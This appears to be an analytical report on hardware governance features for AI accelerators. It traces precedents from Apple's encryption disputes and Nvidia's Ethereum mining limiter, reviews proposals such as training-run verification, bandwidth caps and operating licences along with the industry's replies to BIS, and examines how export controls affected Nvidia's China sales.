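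CyberInsider reports that the tribunal dismissed Apple's first case, but that Apple filed a second complaint in July 2026 against the narrower order. The case became public when the tribunal notified two campaign groups, Privacy International and Liberty (2026), which have their own challenge to the notices. In August 2026 both challenges were before the tribunal, and Apple was still not offering the feature to new British users.

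### What refusal cost Apple

Public opinion in 2016 was divided, and poll results depended on how pollsters worded the question. In February, the Pew Research Center found that 51% of Americans thought Apple should unlock Farook's phone and 38% thought it should not. A Reuters/Ipsos poll the same week found that 46% agreed with Apple's opposition to the order and 35% disagreed. Among iPhone owners in Pew's survey, 47% thought Apple should unlock the phone and 43% thought it should not, so the views of its customers gave Apple no clear commercial reason to refuse or to comply.

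Apple's sales figures show no lasting damage from its refusal to help the FBI, but they cannot be used to measure how many buyers the refusal attracted. Apple sold 51.2 million iPhones in the first three months of 2016, 16% fewer than a year earlier and the first year-on-year fall since the phone's launch. But in January, before the court order, it had already forecast a drop in revenue. Annual revenue fell from $234 billion in fiscal 2015 to $216 billion in 2016, then reached a record $266 billion in 2018.

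Prosecutors and Apple disagreed about whether the company was marketing its phones as resistant to search warrants. Prosecutors quoted Apple's website, which had said that "unlike our competitors" Apple could not bypass a customer's passcode. Apple replied that none of the 1,793 advertisements it had run worldwide since October 2014 promoted an ability to block law enforcement. These claims could both be true, because Apple was selling security in general, which protected customers' data from the police as well as from thieves.

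Apple has been more accommodating in China. The U.S. Department of Justice told the California court that China had asked for information about more than 4,000 iPhones in the first half of 2015 and that Apple had produced data 74% of the time. The department also cited reports that Apple had moved Chinese users' iCloud data to state-owned servers and adopted a wireless standard that China required. Apple denied making special accommodations and said it used the same security protocols everywhere. It distinguished answering lawful requests for data it held from building a back door, which it said it had never done for any government.

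Apple could fight the FBI in open court without risking its access to the American market, but it had no comparable protection in China. Greater China supplied about a fifth of its revenue at the time. In 2017 Apple removed many VPN apps, which can bypass Chinese internet censorship, from its Chinese app store. In 2018 it handed the operation of iCloud in mainland China to a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government and began storing the encryption keys for those accounts in China. Apple said Chinese law required the iCloud change.

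### How far the comparison holds for chipmakers

Apple was protecting messages, photographs and everything else on a customer's phone. A location check on an AI chip exposes far less, so a chipmaker that cites Apple's refusals to oppose such checks is using a privacy argument that mostly doesn't apply. Nvidia itself rejected a comparison with phones in 2025, when others used it to argue for kill switches.

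The argument about signing keys applies better to accelerators. A vendor that can sign firmware can be ordered to sign a version that makes the chip report more, run slower or stop working. Orenstein warned in a footnote that if licensed software were enough to tie a manufacturer to a customer's crime, the government's power would reach the makers of almost any connected device. Accelerators also run on their vendors' software. But vendors face this risk whether or not their chips have governance features, so it isn't an argument against location verification in particular.

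Adding a feature can still weaken a vendor's legal position. The telephone company lost in 1977 partly because it already used pen registers, while Apple's defence relied on never having built the software the FBI wanted. The law professors Robert Chesney and Stephen Vladeck, whom Durusau quotes, similarly thought the Act could make a company help the government use existing vulnerabilities in its software, but not create new ones. By that reasoning, a vendor with a working remote-disable function would have given up its best defence against an order to use it. A vendor that already checked locations for its own business would find it hard to argue that a court-ordered check was burdensome or offensive, though it could still resist an order to add a shutdown function.

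Getting compelled firmware onto a chip is harder than signing it. The FBI had Farook's phone and could load software onto it directly. In a foreign data centre, the operator usually installs an accelerator's new firmware, and can delay doing so if it is suspicious. The vendor could hide the change in a routine update, but at great risk to its reputation. Expiring licences remove much of this obstacle, because the operator must keep getting the issuer's permission to run the chip.

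A company under a British technical capability notice is forbidden to reveal it, so its silence can't assure customers that no order exists. Apple's most reliable answer to such demands has been to remove its own access, as it did for passcodes in 2014 and for backups in 2022. A chipmaker can't give up its signing key, because it needs the key to fix security flaws. It could instead design chips to accept new firmware only with both its signature and the owner's approval. That would protect an honest customer from a secret order to the chipmaker, but it would also let a smuggler refuse any update that added a location check.

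## Limits Nvidia put on its own chips, 2017 to 2022

In late 2017 Nvidia barred buyers of its gaming cards from using them in most data centres, and in 2021 it began selling cards that ran at roughly half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Both limits protected its business, and no government had asked for either. Nvidia later designed slower chips to meet US export rules.

### Gaming cards in data centres

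Nvidia sells GPUs for games under the GeForce brand and, at much higher prices, GPUs for data centres, which it then called Tesla. The 2017 restriction was a clause in the licence for the drivers (the software a computer uses to control a card) of GeForce cards and the related Titan line. The clause reads: "The SOFTWARE is not licensed for datacenter deployment", with an exception only for blockchain processing, which includes cryptocurrency mining. Lambda Labs' *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban* dates the change to 30 November 2017, but a cached copy of the licence from 31 December lacks the clause.

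Nvidia wanted the licence restriction because its data-centre chips sold for far more than its gaming cards. The Register's *Nvidia* (2018) compared the GTX 1080 Ti, a high-end gaming card at $699, with the Tesla V100, which cost more than $9,000. The V100 cost about 13 times as much but was about 20 times as fast at double-precision arithmetic, the high-accuracy calculation that many scientific simulations need, so buyers who needed that accuracy had good reason to pay for it. According to bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres*, Nvidia had reinforced this difference by artificially limiting double-precision speed on GeForce cards. But newer work such as machine learning depended much less on double precision, and customers had begun filling data centres with the cheaper cards. The licence restricted this use, which the technical limit no longer prevented.

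Nvidia explained the clause differently, telling reporters that it had never designed GeForce and Titan cards for the heat and round-the-clock operation of a data centre, whereas Tesla cards came with a three-year warranty for such work. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the clause made an exception for blockchain processing, and large mining operations also run cards day and night in crowded racks. Miners were unlikely to buy the more expensive Tesla cards, so exempting them probably lost Nvidia few Tesla sales. DatacenterDynamics reported that many people saw the clause as a way to make customers pay for the Tesla line.

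The licence covers only the driver. Nvidia sells the card outright, but the card cannot deliver its full performance without Nvidia's driver, so controlling the driver gives Nvidia a good deal of control over the card. Under Nvidia's published terms, a customer who breaks any condition automatically loses the licence and must destroy every copy of the driver. The terms also forbid commercial hosting with the software and let Nvidia suspend the licence of a customer who takes part in legal proceedings against it. Customers must agree not to export or use the software in ways that BIS prohibits. The data-centre clause was still in the terms in July 2026.

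Nvidia said its sales staff handled enforcement. When it learned of an unlicensed use, it said, it would ask the customer why and try to meet the customer's needs, case by case. It said it did not intend to stop researchers working below data-centre scale, but the licence does not define a data centre. Asked for a definition, a spokesperson told The Register that data centres were typically larger deployments, often in racks of several servers, that gave many users access to always-on GPUs. A technician at an academic medical research facility complained that the clause left researchers open to legal threats for using cards that were good enough for their work.

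A contract like this works best against companies with a reputation and assets to protect. Dell or HPE could hardly advertise servers full of GeForce cards if that openly breached the licence. A buyer who hides the use, or whose country's courts won't enforce the licence, has much less to fear. Lambda Labs also thought that customers could keep using drivers released before the change.

### What mining was worth to Nvidia

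Miners on the Ethereum network earned its currency, ether, by racing to find a number that passed a mathematical test. Each guess required a calculation called a hash, so a miner's earnings from a graphics card depended on the card's hash rate, usually given in millions of hashes per second (MH/s). GPUs were good at this work, and miners bought gaming cards in bulk as the price of ether rose from under $10 at the start of 2017 to nearly $800 a year later.

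The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US disclosure rules for companies, found in *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022) that Nvidia's gaming revenue grew by 52% and 25%, year on year, in two consecutive quarters of 2017. Nvidia had information that cryptocurrency mining was a significant factor in that growth but left this out of its quarterly reports. Gaming was its largest market, bringing in more than half of its $9.7 billion revenue that fiscal year, and investors wanted to know how much of the growth would last if the price of ether fell.

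Nvidia agreed in May 2022 to pay $5.5 million, about five hours of revenue at its 2017 rate, without admitting or denying the findings. According to the order, senior managers wanted to capture demand from miners while protecting the supply of cards for gamers, and in 2017 they launched a separate line of mining processors for large operations. Nvidia could not track which gaming cards went to miners, so staff had to estimate mining's effect using assumptions and reports from sales staff, particularly in China.

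A mining boom could also hurt Nvidia later. When mining stopped being profitable, miners sold their used cards to gamers, who then had less reason to buy new ones. Smith and Cutress (2021) wrote in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* that the previous bust had significantly hurt both Nvidia and AMD. By early 2021, a new boom had left graphics cards sold out in shops.

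### How the limiter worked

On 18 February 2021 Nvidia announced that its next gaming card, the RTX 3060, would mine Ethereum at about half its unrestricted speed. The card went on sale a week later at a list price of $329. According to Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the driver detected "specific attributes" of the Ethereum algorithm. Nvidia did not publish these attributes, but Ethereum mining was easy to recognise because a card had to continuously fetch small, scattered pieces of a file of several gigabytes, with many fetches for every guess.

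From Nvidia's statements and the technical press, the process went roughly as follows:

1. When the computer started, the card's firmware and the driver authenticated each other. The card accepted only firmware and drivers that Nvidia had signed.
2. While a program ran, the driver examined its calculations for signs of Ethereum mining.
3. Other checks looked for signs that the card was in a mining machine, such as a narrow data connection to the rest of the computer or the absence of a monitor.
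4. If the checks indicated mining, the driver held the hash rate to about 50%.

Smith and Cutress did not know whether the last step lowered the chip's clock speed or kept part of the hardware idle. They expected the limit to be vulnerable, because miners would need to defeat only one driver to remove it from every RTX 3060. An Nvidia spokesman answered the next day that the limit was "not just a driver thing", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia*. He said a secure handshake between the driver, the firmware and the chip would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

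The limiter made mining less profitable but did not eliminate the profit. An unrestricted RTX 3060 could earn about $5 a day in March 2021, enough to recover its list price in 66 days. At half the hash rate, this would have taken more than twice as long, because electricity costs would not have halved too. The longer wait might have led miners to choose another card, but shops were charging far more than list price and miners were buying almost any card they could find.

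Nvidia also said it would not slow cards it had already sold, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*. It could not easily have slowed them, because owners could have kept their existing drivers.

Nvidia offered miners a new range of Cryptocurrency Mining Processors, or CMPs. These cards had no display outputs, which improved airflow and made them useless for ordinary gaming. The four models ran at 26 to 86 MH/s. The fastest had a rated efficiency of 0.27 MH/s per watt, against 0.44 for an RTX 3080 gaming card. The comparison is rough because the first figure came from Nvidia and the second from a mining website. Smith and Cutress thought the new cards would make financial sense only at low prices.

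The mining cards had a clearer benefit for Nvidia, which could charge miners whatever they would pay without raising prices for gamers. The cards also could not return to the gaming market second-hand, which miners disliked because they counted on resale to recover part of their costs. Smith and Cutress still expected the mining cards to be the more successful half of the plan.

### How the limit came undone

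Nvidia itself caused the limiter's first failure. In March 2021 it released a driver for developers that lacked part of the limiter, which let some RTX 3060 owners mine at full speed. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported the problem on 16 March, less than three weeks after the card went on sale. The signature checks did not block the driver because Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia withdrew the driver and called the release inadvertent, but copies had already spread, and the driver had no expiry date. However, some of the other checks still worked, and the driver was for Windows, while most industrial miners used Linux.

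Nvidia then strengthened the limit on new cards. Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* on 29 April that RTX 3060 cards shipping from mid-May would reject the faulty driver and anything older than the latest release. He inferred that Nvidia had blown tiny fuses in the chips. A blown fuse is permanent, so it can stop a chip from ever accepting old firmware. The newer firmware would then require a newer driver, which would apply the limit. The change did not affect RTX 3060 cards that people had already bought.

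Later in May Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling presented this as help for gamers in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Nvidia marked these cards "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, so that buyers could tell them from the unrestricted versions, but it did not relabel the revised RTX 3060. The release schedule in AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* shows no limited version of the RTX 3090, the most expensive card in the range and the fastest at mining.

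Miners kept trying to get around the limit and recovered much of the lost speed. On 7 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that its software could remove the limit completely on some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). That was a little over 14 months after the first limited card went on sale. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, so the limiter no longer served a purpose.

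### The extortion demand

Criminals also tried to force Nvidia to remove the limiter. On 23 February 2022 Nvidia learned that intruders had broken into its network. A group called Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and published stolen files, including usernames and scrambled passwords for more than 71,000 employee accounts. According to Packet Storm's *Cybercriminals Who Breached Nvidia Issue One Of The Most Unusual Demands Ever*, the group then demanded a firmware update removing the limit from every 30-series card and threatened to leak a large folder of hardware files if Nvidia refused.

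The group later made a further demand, quoted in ThreatDown's *Nvidia, the ransomware breach with some plot twists*, that Nvidia make all its current and future drivers open source by Friday 4 March. It threatened to publish Nvidia's chip designs if the company refused. By then miners could already get about 70% of the full hash rate from limited cards, so meeting the original demand would have helped them less than it seemed. Nvidia did not release the update the group wanted.

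Lapsus$ said it was acting for miners and gamers, but it could have chosen the limiter simply because opposing it was popular. It would probably have demanded something else if the feature had not existed. Even so, the episode shows that when only one company can lift an unpopular restriction on millions of devices, criminals can try to coerce it into doing so, just as a court can order it to. If the restriction were on advanced accelerators, a foreign government might also try to coerce the company.

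### Functions that need a licence

Nvidia's virtual GPU software resembles an expiring operating licence more closely than the mining limiter does. It lets several virtual machines (simulated computers running on one server) share one physical GPU. Nvidia sells it mainly for remote desktops and graphics workstations. Each virtual machine obtains a licence over the network when it starts and returns it when it shuts down.

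Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* describes how a virtual GPU's performance degrades without a license. The GPU first runs at full capability. After 20 minutes, the software caps graphics at 15 frames per second and slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on GPUs. After 24 hours, the cap falls to three frames per second and CUDA stops working. According to documentation Nvidia updated in March 2026, unlicensed virtual GPUs still cannot use CUDA.

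Business customers therefore already accept Nvidia products that lose most of their usefulness without a licence. They know the terms when they buy, and the gradual slowdown gives administrators time to fix a fault. Much of the scheme still relies on trust, because Nvidia enforces the licence for several kinds of use only through the contract. In those cases, Nvidia's diagnostic tool shows the product as licensed even when nobody has obtained a licence from the server. Such a report is acceptable for billing honest companies, but a regulator could not rely on it.

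Intel put its lock in the processor itself. Its On Demand scheme, mentioned earlier as a commercial relative of operating licences, covered functions on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. Customers could pay once to activate a function or, through some suppliers, pay according to use. The functions Intel lists are a security upgrade and several circuits that speed up tasks such as moving data. According to *Intel Software Defined Silicon* (Box, 2022), software first writes a certificate containing a key into the processor's permanent memory. It then supplies a token, which the processor checks with that key before turning on the function.

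The scheme seems to have ended. Intel archived its public code on 10 November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website, and it does not offer the scheme on its current Xeon 6 processors. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that customers objected to paying extra for circuits already in the processors they had bought. An earlier Intel scheme of this kind, for the Pentium G6950, was also unpopular. These buyers objected to the price, not to surveillance or foreign control, but their reaction suggests that customers are likely to resist a lock on hardware they have paid for, even when they would benefit from unlocking it.

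### From gaming cards to accelerators

Nvidia's record makes it hard to argue that usage limits on GPUs are impractical in general. The company began shipping cards with a stronger limit about two months after the faulty driver. It did not have to design a new chip, because it could reuse the signature checks that the cards already had.

Ethereum mining was unusually easy to detect because every miner ran the same algorithm, and nobody could change it without the agreement of the whole network. AI developers can rewrite their training code whenever they like. The same code may also be lawful for one customer and forbidden to another, so examining the chip's arithmetic wouldn't distinguish the two cases. Location verification avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the chip is computing.

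The attackers were also weaker than those a governance feature would face. Miners stood to gain only a few dollars per card per day, and the limit still lasted little more than a year on some models. A state that wants advanced AI can spend much more and can take chips apart in its own laboratories. It would also gain more from partial success. A miner who recovers 70% of a card's speed may still prefer another card, but a military laboratory with no legal supply would gladly take an accelerator running at 70% of its full speed.

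Little evidence suggests that the limiter drove customers away from Nvidia. Its gaming revenue rose 61% to about $12.5 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2022. But this is weak evidence about trust, because cards were so scarce that someone else would have bought any that an offended customer refused. Most gamers also stood to benefit from the limit, and Nvidia announced it before the first limited card went on sale. By contrast, a foreign cloud company would gain nothing from a limit required by the US government unless the feature made chips easier to import, and it would have to consider whether a later update might make the limit stricter. Nvidia cannot promise on a government's behalf to leave existing chips alone, as it could for gamers' cards.

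Nvidia also had its own reasons to repair the limiter when it failed. Each gaming card that went to a miner left one fewer for the customers Nvidia wanted to keep, and the miner might later resell it cheaply, in competition with Nvidia's new products. A chipmaker enforcing a government's limit on accelerators might lose a sale with every loophole it closed, so it would have much less reason to look for them.

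## First proposals for AI chips and the industry's replies, 2022 to early 2025

In October 2022 BIS published rules restricting exports of advanced accelerators to China. Over the next two years researchers proposed several ways for chips to help enforce the rules. In most of these proposals, chipmakers' commercial reason to cooperate was permission to sell in markets that export rules had closed or might close. BIS asked for comments on the idea in October 2023. The chipmakers' trade association warned against it, and by early 2025 no chipmaker had announced a governance feature in return for easier exports.

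### Checking training runs

A computer scientist at Harvard wrote the most detailed early plan. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described how a government could check whether anyone had used large numbers of accelerators to train a model in breach of agreed rules, such as a limit on total computation. The plan had three parts:

1. Firmware on each accelerator occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
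2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data and settings. An inspector examines a random sample of chips and checks that training according to the transcripts would have produced the snapshots.
3. Governments track chips through the supply chain so that nobody can hide a stock of them.

The developer would hand over hashes, which are short fingerprints of the files, so the inspector would not need to see the model or its data.

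Sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. If a fraction *f* of a company's chips took part in a forbidden run and logged it, a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them with probability of about

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For *f* = 1%, a sample of 300 chips gives a 95% probability, whether the company owns ten thousand chips or a million. But the calculation fails if the company can leave chips off its inventory, so the plan depends on tracking the company's chips.

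Shavit's plan required chipmakers to write the logging firmware and provide hardware that could attest that a chip was running it. The paper described only an indirect benefit to them. If the US and Chinese governments could agree on permitted uses of controlled chips and verify those uses, they might prevent or reverse export restrictions, but no chipmaker could bring about such an agreement on its own.

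Shavit acknowledged that the plan also had gaps. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of accelerators, many without the necessary security hardware, and the system could not detect small training runs. Researchers have continued to work on methods of proving what a chip has trained, but these are still among the least mature governance features.

### BIS's question

BIS raised a narrower idea in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that tightened its chip controls that October. In the second of seven questions for public comment, BIS asked about "technical solutions" that would prevent customers from combining large numbers of controlled accelerators to train powerful models. It suggested that it could exempt chips with such limits from classifications 3A090 and 4A090, so that chipmakers could sell them without an export licence.

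BIS gave the example of a fixed group of up to 256 accelerators. They could exchange data quickly with one another, but the group's data exchange with the outside would be limited to 1 GB per second in at least one direction. The devices would recognise one another by cryptographic signatures, with the private keys held in a tamperproof root of trust.

A rough calculation shows why this would hinder large training runs. When several groups train one model together, they commonly share proposed changes to the weights after every step. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 200 GB, which takes 200 seconds to send at 1 GB per second. A training step might otherwise take a few seconds. But if the groups could train well while sharing changes only once every 500 steps, the average delay would fall to 0.4 seconds a step. The cap would therefore work only while developers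 needed frequent communication.

BIS asked for designs that would be difficult to circumvent, and for estimates of their cost, timetable and likely demand. Demand was uncertain because buyers could never join capped chips into a larger cluster. BIS extended the comment deadline to 17 January 2024 and recorded 41 comments on the rule as a whole.

### What researchers asked of chipmakers

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, took up BIS's question in a January 2024 paper and used its wording in the title. They examined fixed groups and operating licences that work without an internet connection. Chipmakers would have to change their hardware for either one, and in return would get the exemption BIS had suggested. O'Gara and colleagues later cited the paper and work by a bipartisan group of senators as signs of growing interest in AI hardware.

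CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), published nine days before BIS's deadline, proposed much more. It called for a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from operating unless its firmware and, where the rules required one, its operating licence were up to date. CNAS suggested starting with firmware updates for exports to places with a high risk of diversion. Later chips would show evidence of tampering, and eventually they would resist it.

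The report assumed that chipmakers wanted foreign sales enough to pay for most of this work themselves. It proposed "advance export market commitments", modelled on contracts in which governments guarantee a market for a new product such as a vaccine. If a company added specified security features, the Commerce Department might promise not to extend export controls to new countries, or might relax its presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China. CNAS pointed out that this would cost no public money. However, the commitments would permit sales without guaranteeing them, so a chipmaker, unlike a vaccine maker with such a contract, would bear the full risk that foreign customers did not want its product.

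IAPS made the least demanding proposal, recommending that chip designers experiment with inexpensive location-verification software on the chips most at risk of diversion. It argued that preventing diversion would reduce the need for export bans and licence requirements covering whole countries. But looser country rules would benefit every chipmaker, including those that had done nothing, while only the first company to adopt the software would risk offending its customers.

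Location verification has since come closest to adoption. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists periodic location checks among the measures that the Chip Security Act could require before export. Nvidia first offered its own location software as an optional service, then announced in November 2026 that it would require non-US neoclouds to use the software.

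The more ambitious features remain research designs. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding general-purpose mechanisms to accelerators to support international agreements on AI. Two of its four authors worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposed putting thousands of separate security blocks on each chip, because a sophisticated physical attack could defeat a firmware off-switch at a single point.

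### The replies to BIS

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade association, replied on the last day for comments. Its members include Nvidia, AMD and Intel and account for more than 99% of the American semiconductor industry's revenue. *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) runs to 21 pages but answers the question about technical solutions in three sentences. It gives no design, timetable or cost estimate. Because it is a joint letter, it does not show whether Nvidia, AMD and Intel disagreed with one another, or whether any of them also wrote to BIS separately.

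The association argued that the harm to American suppliers would go "well beyond the cost of designing and implementing such a mechanism". It said foreign customers would avoid American chips with these features because they would worry about privacy and about the US government monitoring how the chips were used.

This does not fit BIS's example well, because a cap on data leaving a group of chips can work without reporting anything to anyone. But the association was writing about on-chip governance in general, and a foreign buyer could not easily confirm that a capped chip did nothing else.

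The association cited the effects of export controls as evidence that customers would leave. It said many foreign companies, including some the rules did not directly affect, were choosing non-American parts to avoid future restrictions. Overseas customers bought more than 80% of the chips American companies sold, so even a modest shift would be costly. In the first eight months of 2023, local manufacturers won nearly half of the equipment tenders from Chinese chip factories.

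These examples show that buyers look for substitutes when American supply becomes unreliable, but they do not measure the effect of a governance feature. They could even support adding one, because if export controls were driving customers away, a feature that led BIS to loosen the controls might bring some customers back.

The association also thought it "highly unlikely" that anyone could track semiconductors this way, because the industry ships more than a trillion a year. This was its weakest argument, because BIS had asked about accelerators in two export classifications, a tiny fraction of that trillion, and about limiting how customers connect them.

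The association wanted easier exports, but through rule changes that needed no new engineering. It asked BIS to exempt chips sold through ordinary retail channels and to make less powerful data-centre chips eligible for a scheme in which the exporter notifies BIS before shipping instead of applying for a licence.

In *FLI Response to BIS*, Chaudhry and Klein (2024) of the Future of Life Institute argued that export controls can be evaded and also block harmless uses, while limits built into hardware could target particular applications. They wrote that relaxing controls for demonstrably low-risk customers in China would help American companies. They expected little resistance because the features could protect users' privacy and because leading accelerators already had security modules.

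The association's letter in the same round of comments contradicted that expectation. Chaudhry and Klein were also too optimistic about cost. They concluded from the existing modules that chipmakers could modify their chips without serious costs, but CNAS expected that securing such modules against determined attackers could take years.

### Why chipmakers did not volunteer

The argument for adding these features voluntarily was that chipmakers might be able to sell a chip that could prove its location, or one that could not join a large cluster, in places where they could not sell an ordinary chip. CNAS added that companies that moved early would have a head start in showing compliance. Several other factors probably outweighed these incentives.

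BIS had asked about an exemption but had not promised one, and a company would have wanted a firmer commitment before spending years on engineering. By early 2025 BIS had adopted no such exemption, and in January of that year its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended licence requirements to many more countries. Chipmakers already found the licensing system hard to predict. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that companies could learn whether a type of product would get a licence only through rumours and market research. It also said BIS had created its new notification scheme before deciding how officials would review the notifications.

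Chipmakers also had an easier way to keep selling, by making slower chips that fell below the export thresholds, as Nvidia did for China. The rules could change again and close that market, but until then customers got chips that no outsider could restrict.

The association asked BIS to speed up licences for competitors' comparable products whenever it licensed one company's product, ideally so that they all took effect on the same date. That would have protected a company from losing customers to a rival that happened to get its licence first. But if BIS had applied the principle to chips with governance features, a company that took the commercial risk of going first would have had little time to profit from its head start.

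The advocates' arguments gave foreign buyers reasons to worry. CNAS told policymakers that the features, once built into chips, "need not be used immediately" but would allow a rapid response to new threats. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the report, told Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, that the licences could also prevent anyone from deploying a model until it had passed a safety evaluation. This flexibility appealed to governments, but for customers it meant that a feature introduced to stop smuggling could later restrict lawful work.

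### AI developers and secure hardware

AI developers had their own reasons to want more secure chips. In May 2024 OpenAI published *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, which called for accelerators that could prove their identity cryptographically. A developer could then keep a model's weights encrypted until they reached an authorised chip, so a thief who copied the files could not use them.

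OpenAI endorsed attestation and encryption to protect models from theft. It did not call for location checks, government-issued operating licences or remote shutdown. Governance features need much of the same hardware, but in OpenAI's version the model's owner decides which chips may run the model.

OpenAI employees also helped write *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2024 report that went further. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance?*, the report discussed physical limits on links between chips, remote enforcement, and control shared among several parties, though the employees' authorship did not make these options OpenAI policy.

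The Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security, a start-up, demonstrated how a model's owner might use similar controls commercially. In the scenario Chaudhry and Klein described, an owner leases a model to a customer, who runs it on their own machines. The hardware hides the weights from the customer, reports how much computing the model does and lets the owner shut the model down. The prototype ran on Intel server processors, but this does not imply that Intel endorsed it. The prototype was too slow for practical use, and some hardware attacks still worked against it.

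Such a lease avoids much of the commercial problem that the chipmakers' association raised. The customer accepts the controls to get a valuable model, and the off-switch stops only that model, so the chip can still do other work. A chipmaker can sell the underlying security hardware to model owners without asking its customers to trust the US government.

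## Chip sales to China and what restrictions cost, 2022 to 2026

China supplied about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue before the United States restricted accelerator exports in 2022. In November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its licensed data-centre accelerators to China. Nvidia had not imposed a governance feature on its Chinese customers, so its sales figures are much better evidence about the effects of export bans and Chinese policy than about distrust of such features.

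### Revenue and export rules

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2026 mostly covers calendar 2025. The table classifies customers by billing address for fiscal 2022 and 2023, and by headquarters from fiscal 2024. The later figures come from Nvidia's annual report, as reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*.

| Fiscal year | China revenue, including Hong Kong | Share of total | US rules during the year |
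|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% | None specific to AI accelerators |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% | Licence requirement for the A100 and H100 (August 2022); first BIS rule on accelerators (7 October 2022) |
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% | Tighter BIS rule (17 October 2023) |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% | Limits on exports of high-bandwidth memory (December 2024); Framework for AI Diffusion (January 2025), which the next administration dropped |
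| 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% | Licence requirement for the H20 (April 2025); case-by-case review for the H200 (January 2026) |

Counting revenue by billing address gives a much lower figure for fiscal 2025, $17.1 billion, according to Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*. Neither method measures how many chips run in China. A server maker with Chinese headquarters, such as Lenovo, may sell its machines anywhere, and a Taiwanese assembler may sell to China. The totals also include gaming cards and networking equipment.

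Until 2025 the controls slowed Nvidia's growth in China but did not stop it. By billing address, its China revenue almost tripled between fiscal 2023 and 2025. China's share of the total fell because sales elsewhere grew faster. In November 2023 Nvidia had told investors that it expected sales to decline in China and other restricted markets, which had supplied about a quarter of its data-centre revenue, but predicted that growth in other regions would more than offset the decline (Fortune, 2023).

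AMD's China revenue was $5.2 billion in 2022 (22% of its total), $3.4 billion in 2023 (15%) and $6.2 billion in 2024 (24%). Most of it came from processors for personal computers and servers, so AMD had much less accelerator business in China to lose.

### Chips built to fit the rules

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached thresholds for both its arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. The link threshold was 600 GB per second, which Nvidia's A100 reached with twelve links of 50 GB per second each. About a month later, Nvidia confirmed that it was selling the A800, a version of the A100 with eight links, for a total of 400 GB per second. In 2023 it followed with the H800, a version of the H100 with total link speed reduced from 900 to 400 GB per second. The H800 was also far slower at double-precision arithmetic, which AI work rarely needs.

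BIS closed this route in October 2023 by dropping the link test. It now scored each chip by total processing performance, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. For 16-bit numbers, the H100 scores

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scores

148 × 16 = 2,368.

The H20's score was just over 1% below one of the new limits, 2,400. BIS also limited performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area. The H20's density was about 2.9, and a chip with its score needed a licence if its density was 3.2 or higher.

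The H20 had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory was larger and faster. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model, so customers still wanted the H20 for that work. Nvidia had complied with the export rule while keeping as much as it could of what customers wanted. Chipmakers would likely respond to a requirement for governance features in the same way.

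AMD made a similar product, the MI308, a slower version of its MI300X accelerator.

These chips show that vendors can change a product within months when a sale depends on it. But their engineers mostly disabled parts of existing designs, so the A800 is weak evidence of how quickly a vendor could add features that need new silicon.

### The H20 write-down and the 15% arrangement

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that its H20 chip now needed an export licence. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. It took a $4.5 billion charge for stock it could not sell and supplies it had committed to buy. The following quarter H20 revenue fell by $4 billion, according to AlphaStreet, and Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers. AMD took a charge of about $800 million, mainly for the MI308.

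The loss was so large partly because Nvidia had made the H20 for China, and few customers elsewhere wanted it when they could buy faster chips. Building a governance feature into Nvidia's ordinary chips would carry less of this risk, since Nvidia could sell those chips elsewhere if a government closed one market.

In July 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow H20 sales to China again under licence. In August it announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. Lawyers questioned the arrangement because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the main export control statute forbids fees for licence applications. Fortune (2025) reported that, at the end of August, Nvidia said the government had still not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect. Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion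 to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if geopolitical issues eased.

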